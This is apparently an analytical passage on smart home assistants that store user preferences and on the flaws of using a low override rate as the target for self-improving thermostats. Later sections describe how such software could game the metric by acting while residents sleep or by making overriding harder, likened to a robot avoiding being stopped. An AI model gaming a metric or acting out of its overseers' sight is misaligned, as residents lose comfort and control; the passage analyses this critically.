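*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes IoTGPT, an assistant that divides each request into smaller tasks and saves the results for reuse. If someone asks it to get the bedroom ready for sleep, it stores settings such as cooling to 20°C under the heading "sleeping". When the person corrects it, the assistant applies the correction immediately and saves it for next time. Saving a correction under an activity is better than saving it under a time such as Thursday at ten, since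 people don't always go to bed at the same time. But IoTGPT still saves every correction, as the original Nest did, so someone who asks for a warmer bedroom during a fever may find it too warm a week later.

Other assistants keep preferences as sentences in a file. The test version in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) contained entries such as "The user prefers the AC set to 21 degrees at bedtime". The assistant scored above 0.9 for accuracy on memory tasks. In 15 cases it used its memory tools when the request had not mentioned memory. That helps if the stored preference is current, but it can surprise people who have forgotten saying it. A resident could read the file and delete a line, which is much harder with a schedule that an algorithm has averaged from hundreds of dial turns.

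*AdaHome* (2026) argues that assistants which only look up past interactions struggle to keep old preferences while adapting to new behaviour. Retraining the model for each household could help, but it needs too much computing power for a small home device. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) criticises earlier assistants for treating memory as background information, and tests whether models can turn stored memories into the right commands.

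Such tests mostly reward remembering. In one task from *SMH-Bench* (2026), the user says "Time to sleep", and the assistant must recall that the user prefers 50% humidity, the light off and the device in its fall-asleep mode. Other tasks have the user correct an earlier command. A useful additional task would involve a user who asked for 60% humidity last week because of a cough and has since recovered, so the assistant should return to 50% instead of following the more recent humidity instruction.

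### Why a low override rate is a bad target

A designer who wants software to improve by itself needs a number for it to optimise. The override rate is a tempting but unreliable choice. Every thermostat records it and, other things being equal, a better schedule will lower it, but it also falls if overriding becomes harder or people stop noticing what the system does.

The intervention model can be used to quantify this. In the earlier example, each degree of cold counts as one unit of discomfort and overriding takes 1.5 units of effort, so a resident whose room is 2°C too cold overrides on 84% of evenings. The resident's burden is 2 units on evenings when they put up with the cold and 1.5 when they override, or about 1.6 on average. The table compares three changes that each reduce the override rate to 16%.

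| Change | Override rate | Average cost to the resident per evening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.6 |
| A better schedule, only 1°C too cold | 16% | 1.1 |
| Overriding takes more effort (2.5 units) | 16% | 2.1 |
| The resident notices on only 19% of evenings | 16% | 1.9 |

Software that optimised the override rate would treat all three changes as equally good, although only one of them benefits the resident.

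Adding energy costs, as Mozer did, doesn't solve the problem if overrides are the only measure of discomfort. Suppose the software counts each override as 20p of discomfort, and a colder room saves 8p on evenings when nobody overrides it. At an override rate of 84%, the colder room saves about 1p an evening and costs 17p, so the software would abandon it. At 16%, it saves about 7p and costs 3p, so the software would keep it. Moving the temperature control to a submenu could reduce overrides enough for the software to keep an uncomfortable setting.

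If software can choose when to act and is penalized only when someone objects, it will learn to make changes while people are asleep or in steps too small to feel, even if nobody intends this. This resembles Carey's faulty robot, which avoids the situation where a person could stop it. The thermostat can learn this behavior without any concept of being stopped, because changes at three in the morning bring fewer penalties.

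The Southampton figures show a milder version. Direct learning had the fewest setpoint changes on the home page, but it was also the design that could require several presses to change the setpoint by half a degree. The groups were too small to tell whether the extra presses caused the difference, but a company that tracked only the number of setpoint changes would have had good reason to choose this design.

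Designers could make the measure harder to distort by keeping the controls the same when they compare two versions of the software, as Nest Labs did in its trial. They could also count schedule edits, boosts and disabled features along with setpoint changes, and record failed attempts to override. None of this would reveal discomfort that people put up with, so designers would still need to survey a random sample of residents. They should not train the software on those answers if it can influence who replies.
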